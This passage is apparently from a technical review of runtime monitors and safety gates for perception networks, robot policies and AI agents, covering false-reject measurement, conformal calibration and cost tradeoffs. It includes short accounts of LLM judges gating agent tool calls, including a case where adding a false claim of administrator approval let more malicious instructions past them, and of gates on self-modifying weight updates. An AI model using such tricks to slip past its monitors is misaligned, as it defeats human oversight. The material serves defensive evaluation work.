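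In the simplest version, every image counts separately and all mistakes are equally bad. The safety gain is then the share of all images that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. The residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and the availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects. The availability cost is lower than the false reject rate because it also counts the network's mistakes in its denominator:

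false reject rate = availability cost ÷ (1 − safety gain − residual hazard)

A fuller version can account for rejections that cause harm. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that rejects unsafe emergency landing sites for a drone. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored each candidate site separately, but about a third when they scored the site where the drone finally landed. Rejecting a good site can leave the drone with no safe alternative, so the safety gain on a single image can be negative.

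### The same monitor scored per image and per run

The group's emergency-braking simulation shows how much the scoring matters. In it, a car is driving along a city street when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if a neural network detects a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. A monitor also stops the car if the image has too little contrast or detected objects appear implausibly from one frame to the next.

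The researchers ran the scenario 53 times, with 220 frames in each run. They degraded the images with smoke, rain, sun flare and nine other effects, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image separately | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor performed better when scored by image than by run. It caught 76% of the network's errors and rejected about 9% of the images that the network had interpreted correctly. But any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, a 9% rate would produce the first one after about a dozen frames on average. The car lost 80% of its driving time, an average of 176 frames per run, and the monitor prevented only half of the accidents.

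Some of the lost time followed correct alarms, so false rejection does not explain all of the 0.800. However, accidents occurred in only 15% of the runs without the monitor. Those runs can account for at most 15 of the 80 percentage points, so at least 65 came from runs in which the car would have avoided an accident anyway. Each alarm also loses more driving time in the simulation than it might on the road, because a real car could drive on once the image cleared.

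The per-image measures need careful interpretation when few errors are dangerous. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tested monitors for a network that sometimes misses cars. They counted a miss as hazardous only if the car was in a region directly ahead, which happened in about 0.5% of images, so the safety gain could not exceed about 0.005.

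A neural-network monitor caught about 85% of the hazardous errors, with a safety gain of 0.0048 and a residual hazard of 0.0009. Its availability cost was 0.77, so it rejected about 160 other images for each hazardous one it stopped. The paper's proposed monitor, built from human-readable rules, had an availability cost of only 0.03 but a safety gain of zero. The test contained only about a dozen hazardous images, so these detection figures are rough.

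### Stacking three monitors

Adding more monitors may catch more errors, but if any one of them can reject an input, their false rejections also add up. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns of this in its own pair of failure detectors, even though both had low false positive rates in its tests.

Dario and colleagues measured the effect by combining the three runway monitors described earlier. The position and image-statistics monitors screen each image first. If both accept it, the network looks for the runway and the internal-features monitor checks the result. The last two columns convert the paper's figures into shares of wrong and correct images.

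| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong images caught | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Position and image statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The three monitors together caught about half of the model's errors but also rejected 39% of the images it got right. Rejecting 39% of images at random would have caught 39% of the errors, so the monitors did only nine percentage points better than chance. Most of that advantage came from the internal-features monitor. The model was wrong on about 39% of the additional images that monitor rejected, compared with 19% for the image-statistics monitor and 22% for the position monitor.

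The formula for independent frames also works for monitors that examine the same image. Separately, the three monitors rejected 20%, 19% and 8% of correct images. If their errors were independent, the three together would reject 1 − (0.80 × 0.81 × 0.92), or about 40%, close to the measured 39%. Because the monitors check for different things, as their designers intended, their false alarms hardly overlap.

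The researchers then blurred, brightened or otherwise corrupted the images. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so only the other two monitors could respond. In heavy fog, the network was wrong on 29% of images. The image-statistics monitor rejected 96% of those, but also 94% of the images the network got right. With medium frosted-glass blur, the monitor did worse than chance, rejecting 16% of the images the network got wrong and 22% of those it got right.

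The availability cost can fall even when a monitor has not improved. As Gaussian noise increased, the image-statistics monitor's availability cost fell from 0.679 to 0.400 and then to 0.184, although the monitor rejected almost every image at all three noise levels. The cost fell because the network got fewer images right, which left fewer correct results to lose.

The internal-features monitor failed differently, catching only 6% of the images the network got wrong in the heaviest noise. One likely reason is that it examines the features of runways the network has detected, so it has nothing to check when the network fails to detect the runway.

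### A robot that retreats and tries again

False alarms are easier to tolerate when the system can recover quickly. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that assesses a robot arm's movements before they happen. The robot's policy proposes a chunk of 16 commands, lasting about a second. A video model predicts the outcome, and the monitor scores the chunk's risk from that prediction. If the score reaches the threshold, the robot moves back toward where the last accepted chunk began, and the policy proposes a new chunk.

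The researchers ran 400 simulated trials across four tasks. They could restart the simulator from a saved state, so they replayed every proposed chunk, including those the monitor had rejected, and recorded whether it caused a collision, a dropped object or another hazard. This gave them the full error table:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe chunks | 9,238 | 520 | 9,758 |
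| Hazardous chunks | 32 | 146 | 178 |
| Total | 9,270 | 666 | 9,936 |

The monitor caught 82% of the hazardous chunks and rejected 5.3% of the safe ones. Because only 1.8% of chunks were hazardous, about 22% of its rejections were correct.

Trials averaged about 25 proposals and 1.3 false rejections. If the false rejections were independent, about 74% of trials would have contained at least one. The true share is probably lower, because the policy often proposes a similar chunk again after a retreat, so rejections tend to cluster.

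Despite these errors, the monitor reduced the number of trials with a hazard from 108 to 39, and task success rose from 78.5% to 81.8%. In a smaller set of 160 trials, each false alarm added an average delay of 1.4 seconds. At that rate, false alarms would have added about two seconds per trial in the main run. The braking monitor's false reject rate of 9% was not much higher than this one's, but each of its alarms ended the run.

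Precision was a poor guide to which monitor was better. A rival design tested in the same study rejected almost the same share of chunks, and about 20% of its rejections were correct, two percentage points less than the first monitor's. But it left 62 trials with a hazard, while the first monitor left 39. When hazards are rare, most rejections by either monitor are false, so precision barely reflects the difference in how many hazards they catch.

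The monitor had looked far more precise on a test set where 613 of 1,352 examples were hazardous. It caught 92.5% of those and rejected 8.1% of the safe ones, so about 90% of its rejections were correct. With the same error rates and the mix of chunks from the 400 trials, only about 17% of its rejections would be correct.

### The false positive rate at 95% detection

Papers on anomaly detection often report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for anomaly detectors in reinforcement learning, calculates it by finding the highest threshold that flags at least 95% of anomalies, then measuring the share of normal cases that exceed it. A lower FPR95 is better. A detector that scores cases at random gets about 95%, because it has to flag about 95% of all cases to catch 95% of the anomalies.

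Some papers use the same name for a different quantity. *What Information Matters?* (2026) also reports the share of normal inputs flagged, but *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts normal inputs as the positive cases. It sets the threshold to accept 95% of normal inputs and reports the share of anomalies accepted at that threshold. A score of 10% is a false reject rate under the usual definition, but here it is a false accept rate, and the threshold fixes the false reject rate at 5%.

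With the usual definition, a detector with an FPR95 of 10% can look excellent on a benchmark and still raise frequent false alarms in use. On a benchmark with 1,000 normal and 1,000 anomalous images, it catches 950 anomalies and raises 100 false alarms, so 90% of its alarms are correct. On a camera that takes ten frames a second, almost all of them normal, it flags about 3,600 normal frames an hour. If those frames come in bursts of ten and each burst raises one alarm, the operator gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

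To limit false alarms to one burst an hour, the detector could flag only 10 of 36,000 normal frames, or 0.028%. Its FPR95 is 360 times higher. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also catch fewer anomalies, and the FPR95 doesn't measure how many fewer. A benchmark with 1,000 normal images is also too small to measure a rate of 0.028%, since the expected number of false alarms is less than one.

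Reporting false alarm rates at several thresholds is more informative than reporting only one. *TRIM* (2026), which monitors networks that locate objects in three dimensions, does this for its strongest monitor. The false alarm rate was 76% when the monitor detected 95% of errors, 64% at 90% and 24% at 50%. Even at 50% detection, the monitor would have raised too many false alarms for continuous use.

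An operator with a fixed capacity for handling alarms can also set an acceptable false alarm rate first, then measure what share of anomalies the monitor detects at that rate. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) does this for a fleet of automated vehicles, where someone has to process every alarm. One version detected 23.4% of anomalies at a false positive rate of 1% and 52.9% at 5%. To convert either false positive rate into a daily workload, the operator would also need to know how many pieces of data each vehicle submits for checking and how often false alarms occur together.

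## Bounding the false reject rate from data

An operator who sets a limit on false rejections needs evidence that the gate will stay within it. A test with no false rejections can be weak evidence, because a gate that rejects 1% of safe proposals has a 37% chance of rejecting none in a test of 100 such proposals.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a gate accepts all n safe proposals in a test, and the trials are independent. If the true false reject rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

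p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 300, the exact formula gives 0.99% and the shortcut gives 1%. A gate with a false reject rate above 1% would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of producing no false rejects in 300 cases.

If the gate stops k of the safe proposals, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer false rejections falls to 5%:

sum over i from 0 to k of (n choose i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

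With 3 false rejections in 300 trials, the observed rate is 1% and the bound is about 2.6%. At p = 2.56%, the chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 false rejections are about 0.04%, 0.33%, 1.29% and 3.38%, which add up to about 5%. These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit after n trials with no false rejections is higher, at about 3.7/n.

Qin and colleagues' robot gate blocked none of 493 authorised requests in simulation, so the upper bound on its false reject rate is 0.6%. This bound applies only to requests like the simulated ones.

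Dependence between trials weakens the bound. If 300 trials come from 30 sessions, and every trial in a session gives the same result, the test contains only 30 independent results. With no false rejects observed, the bound is then 9.5% instead of 1%.

For a runtime monitor, testing whole episodes avoids part of this problem. To show that at most 5% of safe 220-frame episodes contain a false alarm, a tester needs 59 episodes with no alarm, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Those episodes contain about 13,000 frames. Showing a per-frame rate of at most 0.023% would take about as many frames, and the tester would also have to assume that neighbouring frames are independent.

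The tester must also fix the gate's threshold before the test. If an engineer loosens the threshold until the gate passes all 300 trials, the lack of rejections is partly a result of that tuning, and the 3/n bound no longer holds.

### Setting a threshold from ranked scores

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold from past cases and still gives a bound. For a monitor that should rarely interrupt successful runs, it works like this:

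1. Train the monitor's score, with higher values meaning more danger, and then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect n successful runs that played no part in the training, and note the highest score in each.
3. Sort these peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Choose a limit α on the false alarm rate, and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest peak, and raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds it.

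With 99 runs and a limit of 5%, k is 95. Suppose the next successful run is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely. Its peak is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It causes a false alarm only in the top five places, so the chance is 5%, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, calibrated a monitor this way for robots that practise surgical tasks such as picking up a needle. The score measures how far the camera image departs from what a learned model predicts from the robot's commands. With a limit of 5% and 19 successful runs, the fewest that limit allows, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest peak score among those runs.

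The main version of the monitor, using the camera on the robot's wrist, detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Averaged over four training runs with different random seeds, the detection rate was 93.4% and the false alarm rate was 4.7%. The 5% bound on false alarms applies to each camera separately, so if either of two cameras can stop the robot, the combined bound is 10%. Lowering each camera's bound to 2.5% would keep the combined bound at 5%, but would require at least 39 calibration runs.

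The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* warns that it may not hold exactly for the particular set an engineer has collected. With 19 independent runs and the threshold set at the highest peak, the chance that the actual false alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the threshold keeps the false alarm rate below 5% needs 59 runs, the same number as in the clean test.

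Small departures from the procedure matter when there are few runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes its false alarm level as approximate because its threshold is the ordinary quantile of the calibration data, without the correction from n to n + 1. With 20 runs and a 5% target, the ordinary quantile is the 19th smallest peak, which a new successful run exceeds with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The corrected threshold is the largest peak, which a new successful run exceeds with probability 1/21, or 4.8%.

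Park, Li and colleagues (2026) used much looser limits in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, averaging their robot monitor's results over limits of 15%, 20% and 25%. Their threshold varies during the run, because a score can rise and fall even when the robot is succeeding. The bound still covers the whole run, but is only approximate for tasks missing from the calibration set.

### Calibrating on failures

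The same ranking can limit missed hazards if the calibration cases are unsafe. The threshold must then be low enough that nearly all of them trigger an alarm. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) prove that their version misses at most ε + 1/(n + 1) of unsafe cases, where ε is a chosen setting and n is the number of unsafe examples. With 50 examples, the second term is about 2%, so a limit of 5% requires an ε of about 3%.

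One test of the method used a robot gripper and a network that predicted whether each grasp would succeed. With the miss rate bounded at 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of good ones. At 10%, it missed 10% and the false alarm rate fell to 4%. When random numbers replaced the network's predictions, the miss rate stayed within its bound, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. The miss guarantee holds for any score, so an operator cannot use it to judge whether a score is good.

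The score was better in a driver-warning test on recorded traffic. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the system kept misses within the bound, and its false alarm rate was well below 1% on one of the two datasets.

Too few failures can force false alarms even when the score is good. With nine unsafe examples, a new hazard is equally likely to take any of ten places in the ranking. A rule that stays silent at even one of those places misses 10% of hazards. To get down to 5%, it has to raise an alarm at random half the time. Luo and colleagues prove the general limit for rules that use only the ranking:

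false alarm rate ≥ 1 − (n + 1) × permitted miss rate

With nine examples and a 5% miss limit, the false reject rate is at least 50%. With 19 examples, the limit no longer forces any false rejections, although a poor score can still cause many.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) used 50 simulated failures to calibrate an alert for test pilots. The simulated aircraft, with randomly varied flight characteristics, performed a rudder manoeuvre, and a run counted as unsafe if sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. The alert had to come at least a quarter of a second before that point. For a 5% miss limit, k is 51 × 0.95, rounded up to 49, so the threshold is the score of the failure that looked second-safest.

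The researchers repeated the calibration with ten sets of failures and tested each monitor on 500 runs. Their method's miss rate stayed below the target. They also calibrated different scores in the same way and compared the share of safe runs that finished without an alert, which is one minus the per-episode false alarm rate. Scoring the aircraft's predicted next state worked better than scoring only recent observations. A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration, did at least as well as the general method, but designers can use it only if they know the exact safety limit.

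Luo and colleagues contrast conformal calibration with a stronger guarantee, which holds at a stated confidence level for the particular threshold in use. With the general inequality they use, limiting the miss rate to 5% at 95% confidence would require about 600 unsafe examples. Fifty-nine independent examples are enough if the threshold is low enough to catch all of them, but a threshold that low may cause many more false alarms.

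### Bounding both errors at once

An engineer with data from both safe and unsafe runs can calibrate two thresholds. The first is set from the safe runs, and a gate that rejects only scores above it keeps false alarms within their limit. The second is set from the unsafe runs, and a gate that accepts only scores below it keeps misses within their limit. A single threshold can meet both limits only if the first is no higher than the second.

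For example, 59 safe runs might have a highest peak of 62, and 59 unsafe runs might have a lowest peak of 70. Any threshold between 62 and 70 keeps both error rates below 5%, with 95% confidence for each bound and at least 90% for the two together. If the highest safe peak were 75, no single threshold would separate the two groups. The gate could still accept runs that peak below 70, reject runs that peak above 75, and refer the rest to a person. Both bounds would hold for the gate's own decisions, but the final error rates would also depend on the person's decisions.

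More calibration data cannot remove a real overlap between safe and unsafe scores. The lowest false reject rate possible at each false accept rate forms the Neyman-Pearson frontier, after the two statisticians who showed how to reach it. The best rule starts by accepting the scores that are most common among safe proposals relative to unsafe ones, and continues until it reaches the false accept limit. In this invented example, a gate sees only three scores:

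| Score | Share of safe proposals | Share of unsafe proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 5% |
| Medium | 25% | 25% |
| High | 5% | 70% |

With a false accept limit of 5%, the gate can accept only low-scoring proposals, so its false reject rate is 30%. At a limit of 10%, it can also accept a random fifth of the medium-scoring ones, and the false reject rate falls to 25%. At a limit of zero, the gate must reject everything, because unsafe proposals occur at every score.

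*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the frontier to agents that send email, move money and use other software tools. No ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information as the original gate can beat the frontier. Better information, such as whether an instruction came from the user or from an untrusted web page, may lower the frontier.

Ray also tested 23 language-model judges on 132 instructions, of which 35 were malicious. At a 5% miss limit, every judge's calibrated threshold blocked everything. Even a perfect judge would have done the same, because the test was too small. A 5% limit needs at least 19 malicious instructions for calibration, and each calibration used half of the data, which included about 17 or 18.

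At a 10% limit, one of the judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of malicious instructions and blocked 78% of harmless ones. At a 20% limit, it missed about 14%, but the upper confidence bound was 26%, so the test did not establish that the true miss rate was within 20%. These numbers come from isolated instructions and do not measure how often the judges would block tool calls in a real task.

### Scrivens's limit on repeated updates

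A system that keeps modifying itself may need its gate to make thousands of decisions. Scrivens derives a limit for gates that accept or reject updates to a network's weights:

share of safe updates accepted ≤ K × (false accept rate)^b

The exponent b lies between 0 and 1, and K depends on how much the safe and unsafe updates differ. The false reject rate is one minus the left side, so it must be close to 100% when the false accept rate is very low.

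To prove this, let A be the set of updates that the gate accepts, and U the distribution of unsafe updates. Let R be how much more common an update is among safe ones than among unsafe ones. The share of safe updates accepted is the integral of R over A, weighted by U. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals of products, gives for any q above 1:

∫_A R dU ≤ (∫_A R^q dU)^(1/q) × (∫_A dU)^(1 − 1/q)

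The last integral is the false accept rate, and b = 1 − 1/q. Extending the first integral on the right-hand side from A to all updates can only increase it, and gives the constant K. The proof requires K to be finite.

If the scores of safe and unsafe updates follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, setting q = 2 gives K ≈ 1.65 and b = 0.5. At a false accept rate of 1%, the bound allows the gate to accept at most 16.5% of safe updates. The exact frontier at that rate is 9.2%, so even the best gate rejects more than 90% of safe updates.

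Scrivens then asks whether a gate can accept safe updates forever while the sum of its false accept rates stays finite. For that sum to be finite, the false accept rate has to shrink as updates continue, for example in proportion to 1/n² at the n-th update. The inequality then forces the share of safe updates that the gate accepts to shrink too. Under the theorem's conditions, this share shrinks so fast that the gate accepts only a finite number of safe updates on average, even if the system never stops proposing them.

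*Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* reports tests of 18 classifiers on the robot controller with 240 weights. Three were gates designed for the task and ran for 500 updates. One of these, a fixed network, accepted 42% of safe updates and 37% of unsafe ones, so it barely distinguished between them. A periodically retrained network accepted 1% of safe updates and 2% of unsafe ones, and an adaptive gate accepted 5% and 9%, so both did slightly worse than chance.

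The other 15 classifiers combined standard learning methods with different descriptions of the weights. Their false accept rates summed to between 49 and 89 over the test, and their safe acceptance rates to between 64 and 112. A deep network that classified all its training examples correctly still had totals of 52 for false accepts and 66 for safe acceptances. All 18 classifiers failed Scrivens's condition.

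The tests are less informative about the theorem than that result suggests. According to the paper, its basic classifiers ran at their natural thresholds and had constant false accept rates. Any constant rate above zero sums to infinity, so a classifier at a fixed threshold fails the condition even if it makes few errors. A closer test would have tightened the thresholds over time and measured how many safe updates were still accepted.

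Another experiment used artificial data in which the researcher controlled the distance between safe and unsafe updates. The last column below converts the paper's limit for 500 updates into a false reject rate, assuming that the false accept rates add up to 1, or 0.2% per update.

| Separation, in standard deviations | Best classifier: false accept rate | Best classifier: false reject rate | Lowest possible false reject rate at 0.2% false accepts |
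|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 45% | 99% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 35% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 22% | 92% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 14% | 81% |

On three simulated robots, the measured separation between safe and unsafe updates was only 0.06 to 0.09. When the separation is this small, an engineer gains little from adjusting the threshold and needs a measurement that distinguishes the two more clearly.

The overlap assumption requires any region that contains a share of the safe updates to contain some unsafe ones as well. The limit does not apply to the Lipschitz ball verifier described earlier, because its ball contains safe updates and no unsafe ones. A classifier that takes all the weights as input could in principle learn to accept the same ball. Ten of the 15 standard classifiers did take all 240 weights as input, so the theorem does not strictly explain their failures. The inequality limits any classifier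 or verifier whose information leaves safe and unsafe updates mixed together.

The shrinking risk budget is a choice, and an operator who can undo a bad update might tolerate a constant false accept rate instead. The budget also doesn't account for how many proposals are unsafe. The expected number of unsafe acceptances is the sum, over all proposals, of the false accept rate times the probability that the proposal is unsafe. If training makes unsafe proposals rare quickly enough, that sum can stay finite even with a fixed threshold.

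Real systems also make a finite number of updates. If all the proposals are safe, then with a separation of one standard deviation and the same total budget of 1, the limit is about 9 safe acceptances in 100 proposals, 33 in 10,000 and 87 in a million. Scrivens acknowledges that a classifier may be good enough for a short deployment with a generous budget. The limit for a finite number of updates also applies to some slowly shrinking budgets that the theorem for infinitely many updates does not cover.

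### When nobody sees the outcome

All these methods require knowing which proposals were safe, but a rejected proposal never takes effect, so its outcome is never observed. Suppose a gate accepts 9,400 of 10,000 proposals, and 9,390 of those turn out to be safe. The false reject rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 600 rejected proposals were unsafe, to 600/9,990, or 6.0%, if all were safe. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

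Repeatedly calibrating a gate on a log of only the runs it accepted can make it steadily stricter. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold to reject 5% of safe runs, then keeps recalibrating to the same limit using only the runs the gate accepted. Each round rejects the highest-scoring 5% of the remaining safe runs. After ten rounds, the gate accepts only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the original safe runs, even though each calibration appeared to meet the limit.

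There are four ways to recover the missing outcomes:

| Method | Source of the outcome | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A simulator carries out the rejected proposal | The simulator reproduces the relevant hazards |
| Silent running | The gate records its verdict, and the real system proceeds | The system is safe enough without the gate |
| Expert review | A person judges the proposal from the record | The record contains the deciding facts, and the reviewer reads them correctly |
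| Random release | The real system carries out a random sample of rejected proposals | A mistaken release does little harm |

Simulation, which Shan and colleagues used for their robot arm, is suited to testing dangerous proposals. Engineers can check the simulator against real outcomes for accepted proposals, but it may still be inaccurate for rejected ones, which may involve contacts or speeds that have rarely occurred on the real robot.

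Silent running provides real outcomes for every proposal, but it does not show what the system would do after a rejection. Ray proves that two systems can have identical logs without a gate and still need different amounts of intervention. After a first block, one system might stop safely while the other proposes a new violation.

Ray's tests with working agents show that a gate can change how a run unfolds. In 389 pairs of runs, one with a gate and one without, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five succeeded only with it. For a more lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. A silent log remains valid up to the first rejection, because the gate has changed nothing by then. It can therefore measure how many safe runs would contain at least one false alarm, but not how many interruptions would follow.

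Expert review takes the fewest resources for proposals that would be dangerous to carry out. But reviewers can make the same mistakes as the gate, as happened with the airline rules in the *NOMOS* audit. An evaluator can measure this by adding accepted proposals whose outcomes are known and hiding the gate's verdicts from the reviewers.

Random release gives direct evidence about the rejections it covers. In the example above, suppose 300 of the 600 rejected proposals are low-stakes, and the operator releases 100 of those at random. If 80 turn out to be safe, the 95% interval for the safe share is about 71% to 87%, or 212 to 262 of the 300. It remains unknown how many of the other 300 rejected proposals are safe, so the overall false reject rate lies between 2.2% and 5.6%, compared with 0% to 6.0% before the release.

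The sample provides no evidence about the high-stakes rejections, even if the gate uses the same threshold for them as for the sampled proposals. The operator also has to record each proposal's chance of release, because a released proposal that had a 1 in 10 chance represents ten rejections, while one that had a 1 in 2 chance represents two.

### When conditions change

A bound from past cases applies to new cases of the same kind. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons a robot's later runs may differ, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate it. If scores for safe cases follow a bell curve and the threshold gives 5% false alarms, a drift that raises every score by one standard deviation increases the false alarm rate to about 26%.

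Even uncommon new conditions can push the false alarm rate above the bound. Suppose 10% of safe runs take place in conditions missing from the calibration data, and the monitor raises an alarm in all of them. If it also raises an alarm in 5% of the other safe runs, the overall false alarm rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%.

A change in the mix of safe and unsafe cases matters less. Luo and colleagues set their threshold using only unsafe examples, so its bound on the miss rate still holds when hazards become rarer, as long as the hazards themselves stay similar. However, the precision of the alarms falls as hazards become rarer.

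Engineers can calibrate on data that includes likely changes in conditions. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAFECAST* for robots that follow written instructions, by adding clutter, rearranging objects and rewording the instructions. They used the altered runs both to train the failure score and to set its threshold, and detection under new conditions improved. They do not claim that the altered runs are interchangeable with later ones, so the exact bound does not apply to those later runs.

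One of their results also shows how a summary score can hide false rejections. On a real robot, adding the altered runs raised the monitor's average F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the precision of alarms. A monitor that always predicted failure scored 0.73, because failures were common and F1 doesn't count successful runs that a monitor lets continue.

Mixing conditions can also hide a high false alarm rate in one of them. If three quarters of safe runs take place in tidy rooms, with a false alarm rate of 1%, and the rest in cluttered rooms, with a rate of 17%, the overall rate is 5%. The monitor meets its overall limit but interrupts about one in six safe runs in cluttered rooms. Calibrating each condition separately would prevent this, but it requires collecting enough runs for each.

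Attackers can change conditions deliberately. Ray added a short, false statement of administrator approval to malicious instructions. At a fixed threshold, the share of these instructions missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. An operator could tighten the threshold to catch the altered instructions, but the gate would then block more harmless ones.

A sudden rise in rejections might come from more hazards or a drifting sensor. The operator cannot tell which from a log without outcomes, but can find out by continuing to release a small random sample of low-stakes rejections and checking whether they were safe. If the safe share of that sample rises along with the number of rejections, the gate has probably become too strict for the new conditions, and the operator needs to recalibrate it on recent runs.

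## What a false rejection costs

Choosing how strict to make a gate requires some idea of what each error costs.

After a false rejection, the system usually loses work or finishes it late. A person may have to review the proposal, and a robot may have to return to its starting position and begin again. The fallback can also do harm, as when a car brakes sharply and unnecessarily and the car behind runs into it. The loss ranges from a second or two, when the robot arm backs up and tries again, to the rest of the run in the braking simulation.

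Suppose a false rejection leaves a warehouse robot idle for ten minutes, which costs $5, and takes five minutes of a supervisor's time, which costs another $5. If a false acceptance does $10,000 of damage on average, it costs 1,000 times as much as a false rejection. This comparison leaves out the safety lost if staff get tired of the gate and switch it off.

### The expected-cost rule

Let R be the cost of a false rejection, A the cost of a false acceptance, and q the probability that a proposal is unsafe. Accepting the proposal has an expected cost of q × A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × R. Rejecting is cheaper when q × A is larger than (1 − q) × R, which rearranges to

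reject when q > R ÷ (R + A)

For the warehouse robot, A = 1,000R, so the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Most rejections near that threshold are false, but they are still worth making. Of 1,000 proposals that each have a 0.2% chance of being unsafe, about 998 are safe. Rejecting them all costs about 998R but avoids about two false acceptances, which would cost about 2,000R.

The rule needs a real probability, which a gate's score often is not. By the 3/n shortcut, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials with no harm to show that a group of proposals has a risk below 0.1%.

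Engineers rarely know A precisely either. The threshold moves with it almost in proportion:

| What the operator believes about A | Average A | Reject above |
|---|---|---|
| It is 100R | 100R | 0.99% |
| It is 1,000R | 1,000R | 0.10% |
| It is 10,000R | 10,000R | 0.01% |
| It is 100R or 10,000R, equally likely | 5,050R | 0.02% |

In the last row, the threshold should be based on the average value of A, because expected cost depends on the average. The larger possibility dominates that average, so the right threshold is about five times stricter than the one implied by the middle figure of 1,000R. Uncertainty about A therefore causes false rejections. If the operator investigates and finds that A is 100R, the gate can accept every proposal with a risk between 0.02% and 0.99%, which it would otherwise have rejected.

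The same costs show whether a gate is worth running at all. It is worth running, compared with having no gate, when its false reject rate is below

(unsafe proposals ÷ safe proposals) × share of unsafe proposals caught × (A ÷ R)

The hypothetical gate described at the start catches 90% of unsafe proposals, which make up 1% of the total. If A is 10R, the gate is worth running as long as it rejects fewer than about 9% of safe proposals. If A is 1,000R, the formula puts this limit above 100%, so even rejecting every proposal would be better than running the system without a gate.

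### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

*RESCUE*, the study of robot monitors mentioned earlier, found the opposite: a correct alarm helps much less than a false one hurts. It tested simulated robot arms controlled by two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The main tests gave each model 481 variations of tabletop tasks, of which OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 and π0.5 failed 55.

The researchers saved the complete state of the robot and its policy every eight or ten steps so that they could return to a saved moment and compare two responses. Either the policy continued, or the arm ran a short recovery script in which it paused, put down whatever it was holding, backed away and handed control back to the policy. They repeated each response several times with small random disturbances, for a total of 128,340 simulated continuations.

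The researchers called a moment recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. Only 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failed runs had a moment that was recoverable by continuing. With the recovery script as a second option, 34 had a recoverable moment. But the script did worse than continuing when the researchers weakened the policy by adding errors to its movements. Of those 51 failed runs, 50 had a moment that was recoverable by continuing, and only 43 had one that was recoverable with the script.

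Timing limited the value of the alarms. In the 34 runs that either response could have rescued, the last recoverable moment typically came around step 64 of 220. One monitor, which counts how long the robot's hand has stayed within a centimetre, raised its alarms in failed runs at step 133 on average. By then, an alarm could often save only the time left in a failing run.

*RESCUE* therefore also asks whether it pays to stop the run at the alarm, reset the robot and try again. The researchers calculated the answer from the records of ordinary runs instead of simulating the resets. They set the cost of one reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1. The highest false alarm rate at which stopping still pays is

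p ÷ (1 − p) × d × c × (T − t) ÷ (Δ + C)

These are the terms, with their values for OpenVLA-OFT and the monitor that watches for lack of movement:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | share of runs that fail without a monitor | 13.7% |
| d | share of failing runs in which the monitor raises an alarm | 87.9% |
| c | cost of one step of robot time, in resets | 0.00103 |
| T | length of a failed run | 220 steps |
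| t | average time of the alarm in a failing run | step 133 |
| Δ | cost of the needless reset, minus the robot time saved by cutting the run short | 0.944 |
| C | average cost of completing a task from a fresh start without a monitor | 0.297 |

Δ is slightly below 1 because a false alarm saves some robot time. On average, false alarms came at step 62 in runs that would have succeeded at step 116. The 54 steps saved are equivalent to 0.056 resets.

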